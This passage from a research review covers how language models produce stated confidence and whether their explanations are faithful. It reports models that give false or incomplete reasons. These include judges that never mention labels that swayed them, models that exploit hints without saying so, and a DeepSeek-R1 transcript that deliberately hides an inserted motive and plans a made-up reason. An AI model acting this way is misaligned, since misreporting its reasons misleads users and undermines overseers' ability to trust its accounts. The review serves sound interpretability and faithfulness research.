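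These results leave open the possibility that the line break stores only the content of the answer, and that the model works out its confidence from that content later. To test this, the researchers used *swapping*, in which they took the activations at the line break from one question and inserted them into another. When the donor question had low confidence and the recipient had high confidence, the recipient's confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects. The recipient's question and answer stayed the same throughout, so the swap had transferred the level of confidence without the subject matter. This is the best evidence that the line break holds a confidence signal.

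*Attention blocking* stops one position from drawing on another, which shows the route the signal takes. For this test, the team used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking the control token did. If the model computed its confidence at the colon directly from the answer, the digit should have changed far more often. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed it in about 20%, in the earlier layers 22 to 28.

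So the signal seems to go from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But even the most effective of these blocks left the digit unchanged about four times out of five. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from line break to colon had no effect, probably because the signal could pass through the 100-plus tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route in the settings they studied, but not the only one, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

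The main pattern also held with a 0-to-100 scale, with maths and multiple-choice questions, and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What the stored signal contains

To see whether the stored signal was more than token probability, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict stated confidence from the activations at the line break. They compared how much variance it explained with and without the six summaries of token probability:

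unique share = (share explained by activations and probabilities together) − (share explained by probabilities alone)

The unique share peaked at 38% of the variation at layer 40, compared with the 10% that the probabilities explained by themselves. Together they accounted for 48%.

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what it writes, so the 38% doesn't measure how much the model uses the signal. Layer 40 comes well after the layers where changing the line break had the greatest effect. The statistical model could also read confidence from the control token, where none of the interventions had any effect.

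Kumaran and colleagues interpret the information that stated confidence adds to token probability as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their description of it as "sophisticated self-evaluation" may be too generous. In their data, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

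The number also depended on where the instructions appeared. Gemma rated the same answers twice, once with the instructions before the question and once with them after the answer. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63, even though the model always picked its most probable token, which ruled out random variation between runs. If an assessment forms automatically as the model processes its answer, the surrounding text still affects either that assessment or how the model turns it into a number. The team kept the wording of each prompt fixed and didn't try to determine which.

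### Confidence as a sign of commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that the extra information reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, they saw each answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The models hadn't been told about this choice when they stated their confidence.

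Kumaran then compared how well the stated confidence predicted two things, whether the model kept its answer and whether the answer was right:

gap = AUROC for keeping the answer − AUROC for being right

Across all combinations of model, question set and prompt, the average gap was +0.16, although one might expect an estimate of correctness to have a gap near zero. The average gap was about as large in the four reasoning (or thinking) models as in the other four. For token probability, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

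Kumaran points out that a positive gap isn't enough to support the idea. Suppose a model's confidence is purely an estimate of correctness, and the model withholds every answer below 70%. Its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, but would predict correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. So he used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence that an answer was right, removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, and tested what was left.

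For the models that didn't reason in writing, the part of stated confidence that token probability can't explain still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted whether the answer was correct no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

This fits the idea of commitment, but it also fits a mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates familiar-sounding answers as more likely to be right, when they aren't. Familiarity would raise its stated confidence and make it keep its answers, while having no relation to accuracy. The leftover confidence would then look just as it does in this study, even though it came from a poor estimate of correctness. Predicting the model's decisions probably can't separate these two explanations.

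The internal measurements link stated confidence and commitment more closely. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran read the activations just after the answer, before the model had received any instructions about keeping or withholding it. These activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66. Steering the model along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often it withheld its answers. This is evidence that stated confidence and the decision to withhold share an internal cause, but not that writing a high number makes the model keep its answer.

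However, writing a confidence score may itself make a model less likely to change its answer. Mistral Large 2 kept only 13% of its answers on the causal questions when Pawitan and Holmes asked it to think again carefully. It kept 98% when they first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. That reassurance probably accounts for some of the difference. But once a model has written that it is 95% confident, the score is part of the text it continues from, and changing the answer would contradict that score.

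### Circuits that inflate the number

Models tend to state too much confidence when they are wrong, and Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the model responsible. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The team measured the model's leaning toward high numbers just before it wrote one:

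leaning = (average raw score for high numbers) − (average raw score for low numbers)

The high numbers ranged from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. A raw score is the value the model gives a token before converting that value into a probability.

For questions the model had got wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases the model then leaned more toward high confidence numbers, as it should if it can recognise a correct answer. In others it leaned toward them much less, and the researchers used those cases to trace the source of the inflated confidence.

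They found the leaning in a small part of the network, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total in each model, eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Mostly the same components mattered on all three sets of questions, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the topic.

Zhao and colleagues describe these components as a circuit for overconfidence. They selected cases in which the model gave more confidence to its own wrong answer than to a correct answer in the same place, so the circuit might respond partly to whether the model would have given that answer itself. This would fit both the higher scores that models give their own answers and Kumaran's idea of commitment.

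The team also tried to improve calibration by suppressing the ten most important components. In Llama-3.2-3B, this reduced the expected calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018. The Brier score afterward was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% confidence for every answer would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.16. The intervention may therefore have brought average confidence down to the right level without better separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Moderate steering gave a slightly better Brier score of 0.146.

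### Separate directions for correctness and confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises a related finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that models represent both how likely an answer is to be right and how much confidence they will state, but along directions at right angles to each other. Kumaran found something similar for correctness and the decision to keep an answer.

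When two directions are at right angles, moving the activations along one doesn't change the reading (the dot product) along the other. Steering a model to state more confidence therefore needn't affect its internal signal of correctness. The two readings can still rise and fall together across questions, because the activations vary more along some directions than others. Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to a right angle. A right angle between the confidence and correctness directions is evidence that stated confidence isn't a copy of the correctness signal, but it doesn't show that correctness has no influence on the number.

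Cacioli's results with a small model, Gemma 3 4B, show that a model's internals can contain a good deal of information about whether its answers are right, with very little of it reaching the stated confidence. The model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. A statistical model that read the activations in a middle layer reached 0.837 on the same questions.

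Training can change that. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then trained it to state high confidence when most of its answers were right and low confidence when most were wrong. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence scores did no better than chance. However, the trained model wrote almost nothing but 5% and 95%, and its answers on the trivia questions became less accurate. Cacioli's preregistered version of the experiment failed, so the successful one needs repeating. Still, it suggests that the link between the internal signal and the stated number depends on how a model was trained, and may differ a lot between chatbots.

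### Models that reason in writing

Most of these experiments removed written reasoning, but many current chatbots reason at length before they answer. Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the line break again affected the stated confidence. Noising the line break didn't, apparently because the model could still get the signal from its written reasoning, where the signal grew stronger toward the end.

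In such a model, the written reasoning can help to produce the number, but its words may not match the model's internal state. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive each step of the reasoning sounds with how certain the model appears to be internally. They didn't study stated scores. For each step, they calculated

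F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is how decisive the wording is and C is the model's internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that they match exactly.

Across seven models and five sets of problems of varying difficulty, Gani and colleagues found that wording and internal confidence often didn't match, and that training a model to reason didn't help. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 62.8% of one set of maths problems right and 6.3% of a set of expert questions, yet its average decisiveness only fell from 0.834 to 0.680. These figures compare decisiveness with accuracy, though, and a model's wording can match its internal confidence even when that confidence is too high.

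Internal confidence is also difficult to measure. The researchers estimated it from token probabilities, from those probabilities combined with the model's activations, and from how often the model wrote an equivalent step when they ran it again. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the expert questions, these estimates averaged 0.607, 0.820 and 0.700. The decisiveness of its wording was 0.545, which is a little too cautious on average by the first measure and far too cautious by the second. A claim that a model's words do or don't match its "real" confidence therefore depends heavily on which internal signal the researcher uses.

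### Whether the findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence collapses when the model can't read its answer, while Seo and colleagues found that confidence can be largely independent of the answer. Both findings can be true, because a model might give low confidence to a scrambled answer and high confidence to any answer that looks reasonable, even a wrong one.

The two studies led by Kumaran also agree more than they seem to, although one describes a sophisticated evaluation of the answer and the other a readiness to stand by it. The first showed only that stated confidence contains something besides token probability, and the second examined what that something predicts. Together, they suggest that the model assesses its answer before anyone asks how confident it is, and that this assessment has more to do with whether it will stick to the answer than with whether the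 answer is right.

The inflation circuit probably acts at a later stage. Zhao and colleagues measured its effect at the last token before the number, whereas the stored signal forms at the end of the answer. One plausible sequence is that the model assesses its answer while processing it, later layers retrieve that assessment and push it upward, and habits with scales and round numbers determine which number the model writes. That would explain how a score can depend on the answer, be too high, and still usually be 85 or 95.

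No one has traced this whole sequence in a single model. The evidence for the inflation circuit comes from models with 3 billion parameters, while the most detailed evidence for the stored signal comes from one with 27 billion. The findings are compatible, but they could describe different processes in different models.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to a chatbot that sorts 40 words and gives itself 85%. An answer of a few tokens has an obvious end, where the model could form an assessment. With a list of 40 answers, the model might assess each one and then combine the assessments, or it might form a single impression of the whole list. If the 85% rates quality rather than the chance of being right, the model may produce it differently.

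### What a later explanation could draw on

These studies are fairly strong evidence that, in at least some models, stated confidence depends on a signal that existed before the model was asked for it, rather than being made up on the spot. They don't show that the reason a chatbot gives afterward comes from the same signal. When a user asks why, the model starts a new computation, and none of these experiments examined the explanations it writes.

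Later tokens can still attend to the activations at the end of the answer, where the signal is stored, so the model's design allows an explanation to draw on that signal. Separate tests are needed to determine whether models can report on their own internal states.

Even a model that could read the signal might learn only how confident it was, not why. In the swapping experiment, moving the signal from one trivia question to another on a different subject changed the model's confidence in the new answer accordingly. If the signal had consisted mainly of a specific doubt, such as uncertainty about a date, it probably would not have lowered confidence in an unrelated answer. The level of confidence therefore seems to be at least partly separate from its cause. A chatbot could correctly report that it was only fairly sure, but still be guessing when it gave missing context as the reason.

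Steering can test this directly. Suppose researchers lowered a chatbot's confidence signal by adding numbers to its activations, so that it gave its sorted list 60% instead of 85%, and then asked it why. The list would be the same, and the 25-point drop would have come from the steering. If the chatbot attributed the drop to a lack of context, its explanation would be false, even though the words did lack context and the score did come from an internal signal.

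## Experiments that plant a hidden influence

Researchers rarely know what produced a chatbot's score, but they can introduce a cause themselves. In a planted-cue test, they add an irrelevant hint or label to the prompt, measure whether the output changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint or label.

### How the test works

Suppose a user asks a chatbot many times to score the same sorted list of 40 words, and half the requests include a note that a first-year student did the sorting. The average score is 85 without the note and 75 with it (the figures are invented). Only the note differs, so it must have caused the 10-point drop. If the chatbot's explanation cites ambiguous words but not the student, it has left out a cause.

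Most published tests use multiple-choice questions instead of scores, because it is easier to see whether an answer has changed. The researcher asks a question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher counts the answer as influenced. The result is usually a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (influenced answers whose explanation mentions the hint) / (all influenced answers)

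The test catches omissions better than it confirms good explanations. A model that mentions the hint may be reporting its influence or only describing a noticeable part of the prompt. Some switches would have happened without the hint, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and in those cases the model is right not to mention it.

### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young summarises in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts for hard reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the position of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure endorsed an answer. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

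Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models by adding six types of hint to exam questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

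Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards a model only for its final answers. This training improved disclosure modestly, then stopped helping. When it taught a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### What newer models do

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Anyone can download these models, unlike the closed ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning behind each influenced answer relied on the hint.

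Overall disclosure was 69.7%, much higher than in the 2025 study, and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the higher overall figure is not good evidence that newer models are more open. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure.

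Models disclosed some types of hint much more often than others. The rate was 79.4% for a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

That last figure may be too low. Young asked each version of a question only once, so the count of influenced answers includes any that would have changed anyway. One of the six hints only reordered the options, and it produced 186 switches to the target answer. The earlier-conversation hint produced 650 switches. If 186 of those also happened by chance, and the models were right not to mention the hint in those cases, then they disclosed it in about 50% of the rest.

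The definition of disclosure matters even more. Young also used a method that first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. This method found that the models disclosed the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged their reasoning to depend on the professor in only about half the cases.

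For a chatbot user, the visible reply matters more than the hidden reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93.0% of the time and never in its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so some of the omissions may come from short replies that explain nothing.

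### Judges that explain a verdict

An LLM judge is closer to a chatbot explaining a deduction, because it has to give a reason for an evaluation. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair they added labels, for example dating the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950, and then swapped the labels. The judge gave its verdict, then a short reason.

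On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72 times out of 100 when that answer had the 2025 label, and 42 times when it had the 1950 label. Swapping the labels therefore reversed at least 30 of its verdicts. Gemini picked the first answer 58 times with the 2025 label and 42 times with the 1950 label. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons, which were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

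In at least 30 of GPT-4o's pairs, the judge praised one answer and later praised the other, although neither answer had changed. Both reasons could be true, since one answer might be clearer and the other more complete, but neither explains why the verdict changed.

A larger study by the same group, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found some exceptions. It tested six judges with labels for date, source, education, age, gender and ethnicity. On the factual questions, the date labels shifted Gemma 3 27B's choices by 37 percentage points and Qwen3-235B's by 32. Gemma mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%. On the stories, the labels still affected the judges' choices, but the judges almost never mentioned them. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points toward stories with the recent date, and it never mentioned the dates.

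The ethnicity labels show why a mention isn't proof of influence. Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points in a set of 100 pairs. A researcher who read only the reasons would have concluded that ethnicity mattered about as much as date.

These acknowledgment rates cover all the reasons, not just those for verdicts that the labels changed. If a label decides 6 verdicts in 100, a judge that reported its reasons accurately might mention the label in only a few of them, so a rate near zero is weak evidence that the judge is leaving out the label's influence. A rate of zero is strong evidence when the shift is 30 points or more. However, the prompt for the factual questions told the judge to consider "correctness and clarity", which may have encouraged it to give such reasons regardless of what had decided the verdict.

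### Asking about text inserted into the reasoning

Most of these experiments examine the explanation a model gives with its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked the model for an explanation afterward, as a chatbot user would. They also planted the cue inside the model's own reasoning.

The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, one item nearly always appeared in the model's answers, in this case Einstein. They then inserted an instruction near the start of the model's reasoning to leave that item out, and let the model continue. Some insertions included a plausible justification, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others included an extreme one, that the model hated humans. Afterward, the researchers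 asked the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

Each model produced 100 lists for each request and type of insertion.

| Model | Justification | Lists that still had the usual item | Later replies that disclosed the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
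| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an insertion, the usual item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the inserted text clearly affected the answers. To count as disclosure, a reply had to give the inserted reason and present it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues classed the other replies as fabricated if they gave a specific but different reason, and as evasive if they stayed vague. One fabricated reason was that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century. The paper reports only the combined share of fabricated and evasive replies, which was 92% after extreme justifications, averaged over the three models, and 60% after plausible ones.

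Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The paper first describes asking the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, but later describes asking it after all 30,000 lists with an insertion. If the question followed every list, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission it hadn't made. If every disclosure came from a list that lacked the item, its disclosure rate for plausible justifications would be about 63% instead of 35.3%. For extreme justifications, it would be only about 7%.

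Because the inserted justification is extreme, the experiment is also a poor guide to ordinary explanations. Developers train chatbots not to express hatred of people, and that alone may stop a model from repeating the inserted text. In the published transcripts, the instructions also described the model's reasoning as private, which could have encouraged it to withhold the reason. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 withheld it deliberately. It recalled the hostile motive in its reasoning, wrote "But I can't reveal that irrational bias," and then planned a reply about the timing of Einstein's work.

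A model can therefore give a false reason whether or not it has access to the true one. In that transcript, the earlier reasoning was evidently still in the text the model was continuing. Some chat software deletes hidden reasoning before the next message, in which case a chatbot asked "why only 85%?" would have to explain the score without the working that led to it.

Where the hint appears also affects the model's explanation. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, when researchers put hostile text in the user's message, the model said it had left out Abraham Lincoln because the user asked it to. When the same text was in the model's general instructions or its own reasoning, the model cited historical criteria instead.

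Hao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations with directions associated with sycophancy, dishonesty and malice. The highest correlation for any item was 0.56, with sycophancy. Because this is only the strongest result, and they report no comparison with honest explanations, it doesn't establish that the false reasons had a distinctive internal cause.

### Labels on nearly identical summaries

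*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined explanations of evaluations in more detail. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair covering the same document. In most experiments, a single language model had written the two summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two human annotators judged a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

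The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- With no labels.
- With "true" labels that attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older extraction program. When a language model had written both summaries, the second label was false.
- With those labels swapped.
- With placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no information.
- With swapped labels first, after which the researchers revealed the true ones and asked for the verdict again.

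For each pair, the judge chose one summary or declared a tie, and explained its choice in a few sentences. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when it used the simplest prompt.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
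| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The paper reports no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 comparisons, sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way, so the larger shifts can't be chance. Adding labels changed the verdicts, but a preference for one kind of author doesn't explain the direction. When the labels were swapped, all five judges still chose summary 1 more often than they had without labels. A preference for the language-model label should have moved them toward summary 2.

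Another test casts doubt on that explanation. When the two summaries were identical except for their labels, the judges declared a tie in 976 to 987 cases out of 1,000, so the labels alone evidently didn't create a preference.

### Verdicts after the true labels appear

With the simplest prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the researchers revealed the true labels. Tapwal and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels. But Mistral and Zephyr had chosen summary 1 every time under both the true and the swapped labels, so if they had just judged each pair again with the true labels, they should have kept their verdicts. Instead, Mistral changed 76% of them and Zephyr 82%.

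A more likely cause is the second request itself, along with being told that the first labels were wrong. The experiment has no control in which the judge gets a second request but no new labels. When Jackson and colleagues asked models whether they were sure of their self-ratings, some models lowered their ratings without any new information. The judges in this experiment may have responded to similar pressure.

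### Problems with the measures

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the effect of labels on verdicts with a figure they call label anchoring:

label anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

F is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. Any decrease counts as zero. Label anchoring is therefore the proportion of the movement that goes toward the label, not the amount. With the true labels and the simplest prompt, Qwen's share of verdicts for summary 1 rose by 0.29 and nothing else rose, so its label anchoring was 1.00. With the evidence-locking prompt described below, the increases were 0.010 for summary 1 and 0.003 for summary 2. Label anchoring was still 0.77, although only about ten verdicts in 1,000 had moved toward the label.

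The figures for swapped labels are also inconsistent with the paper's definition, under which the favoured summary in that condition is summary 2. With a prompt that listed criteria for the judge to consider, Qwen moved strongly toward summary 1, so its label anchoring should be zero, but the paper reports a value close to 1.00.

The measures of the explanations are even harder to interpret. One of them, explanation drift, compares the explanation a judge gives with labels to the one it gives without them, using only pairs where the verdict stayed the same. Software converts each explanation into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The formula is

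drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported drift was 0.75 to 0.81, which implies a cosine similarity of −0.50 to −0.62. That would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts less alike than unrelated passages, which is hard to believe. If the researchers didn't divide by 2, the similarity would be 0.19 to 0.25, which is low but possible. In other tests in the paper, padding one summary or making it sound more confident produced drift of only 0.08 to 0.28. The high figures therefore aren't good evidence that labels made the judges rewrite their explanations.

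Another measure checks whether an explanation's wording is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other. Mistral's explanations were closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time, Llama's 25% to 35%, and the other models' 10% or less. The paper gives no such figure for explanations written without labels, so it is unclear whether the labels affected the wording. Praise for a fluent summary might resemble a description of a language model even if the judge had never seen a label.

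So the study is good evidence that irrelevant labels can change the verdicts of small judges, and much weaker evidence about their explanations.

### Locking the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tested Proof-Before-Preference, a method meant to make judges less sensitive to labels. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, but gives no verdict. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only those notes, which it can no longer change. The scores determine the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

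With this protocol, the labels had almost no effect. Gemma preferred summary 1 in 34 of 1,000 cases without labels and in 39 with either the true or the swapped labels. After the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. They changed 76% to 82% when the prompt listed the same criteria but didn't lock the evidence.

Much of this stability comes from ties. Without labels, judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases under the evidence-locking protocol, but never with the simplest prompt. The printed version of that prompt allows a tie, although the paper says the judge could not choose one. For paraphrases, a tie is usually the right verdict, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also look perfectly resistant to labels. The researchers would need to test the protocol on pairs with moderate differences in quality to show that it can still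 detect them.

Locking the notes also doesn't guarantee that they are unbiased, because the judge sees the labels while writing the notes, and a label could influence which passages it quotes. But the protocol makes the stated reasons easier to check, because a reader can compare each quotation with the text and see whether the scores fit the notes.

### Whether silence makes an explanation unfaithful

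The main objection to planted-cue tests is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model's computation is spread over many components, so any short account of it must omit something. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the answers it influenced, and then checked the same reasoning in other ways.

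One check replaced the model's written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered, even though it never mentioned the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the tests, and in as many as 60% in one. A hint can plausibly work through the stated reasons. For example, a professor's opinion might cause a model to write arguments for option C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C.

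Zaman and Srivastava also generated many answers to each question. With 16 attempts that followed the professor's hint, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often merely incomplete. But if each attempt has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

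1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A result near 90% is therefore possible even if seven out of eight explanations omit the hint, and a user normally reads only one. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was metadata or black squares beside an answer.

The objection does show that an explanation can omit a hint and still be partly true. A judge that prefers an answer because of its date may also have responded to its clarity. But researchers count an omission only when the hint appears to have changed the answer. An explanation that leaves out such a cause is missing something important, even if everything in it is true.

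Planted hints are artificial, but some resemble things users often do, such as giving their own opinion or naming the author of a text. A chatbot's confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating, so an explanation that cites only the question's difficulty is incomplete.

The three-dots check gives less support to a reason that comes after a score, because such a reason can't have influenced the score.

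## Tests that favour self-explanations, and their limits

Planted-cue tests catch explanations that omit a cause, but such explanations can still be quite informative about how a model decides. To measure how informative an explanation is, researchers show it to an observer and check whether the observer gets better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. Self-explanations do fairly well on this measure, and this result is the strongest argument for trusting them.

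### How much an explanation helps an observer

Suppose a chatbot gives its sorted list of 40 words 85% and blames the lack of context. An observer sees 20 altered versions of the list, some with example sentences and some with easier words, and predicts whether the chatbot will score each one above 85%. Without the reason, the observer gets 12 right, and with it 15 (the figures are invented). The improvement is the simulatability gain:

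gain = 15/20 − 12/20 = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15

An observer who starts at 60% can improve by 40 points at most, so researchers also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = 0.15 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

The reason has removed 37.5% of the observer's errors. A normalised gain of 0 means that the reason didn't help, and a negative gain means that the observer made more errors with the reason than without it.

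*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether a patient with certain test results has heart disease. In one task, the model chose which people a self-driving car should hit. Each model gave an answer and an explanation, in random order.

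Five models then acted as observers. They saw the original case and the model's answer, and predicted that model's answer to a similar case, once with its explanation and once without. For most tasks, the similar case came from the same table of records and differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Using existing records kept the cases realistic, whereas editing a record can produce unlikely combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases.

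Explanations from all 18 models helped observers predict the models' answers, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain was largest for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, whose answers observers predicted correctly 70.4% of the time without its explanations and 81.2% with them. The normalised gain for Claude Opus 4.5 was only 28.4%, so the most capable models didn't give the most informative explanations.

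For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations in the visible reply helped observers more than the full written reasoning. The reasoning was over five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. Young found that models mention planted hints far more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so which text is better to read may depend on whether the user wants to predict the model or detect an irrelevant influence on its answer.

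### Where the explanations failed

The normalised gain differed greatly between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made observers' predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight into four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, so the principle it gave, though reasonable-sounding, didn't determine its choice.

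Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The count can include cases that all five observers would also have got wrong without the explanation, so some may simply be hard.

Some errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied from run to run. For Gemma 3 27B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 91.0%, compared with 34.9% for its explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

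The gain also depends on the observer. Without an explanation, observers too often expected a small change in the case to change the answer. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation could reduce this error merely by making the original answer sound firm. The two strongest observers made the error least often and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

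An explanation can also help users predict a model's answers even when it names the wrong feature. In real records, features such as age and blood pressure tend to be correlated. If a model responds to age but its explanation cites blood pressure, the explanation may still predict the next answer when both features change. That is enough for a user who only wants to know what the model will do, but it would mislead one who tries to change the model's answer by changing blood pressure.

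### Stated confidence and informative explanations

In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues relate the quality of an explanation to the model's stated confidence in its answer, which the model labelled high, medium or low. The table shows the combined results for all 18 models.

| Stated confidence | Answers that were right | Observers' accuracy without explanation | Observers' accuracy with explanation |
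|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 67.4% | 79.4% |
| Medium | 58.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% |
| Low | 67.8% | 59.4% | 63.9% |

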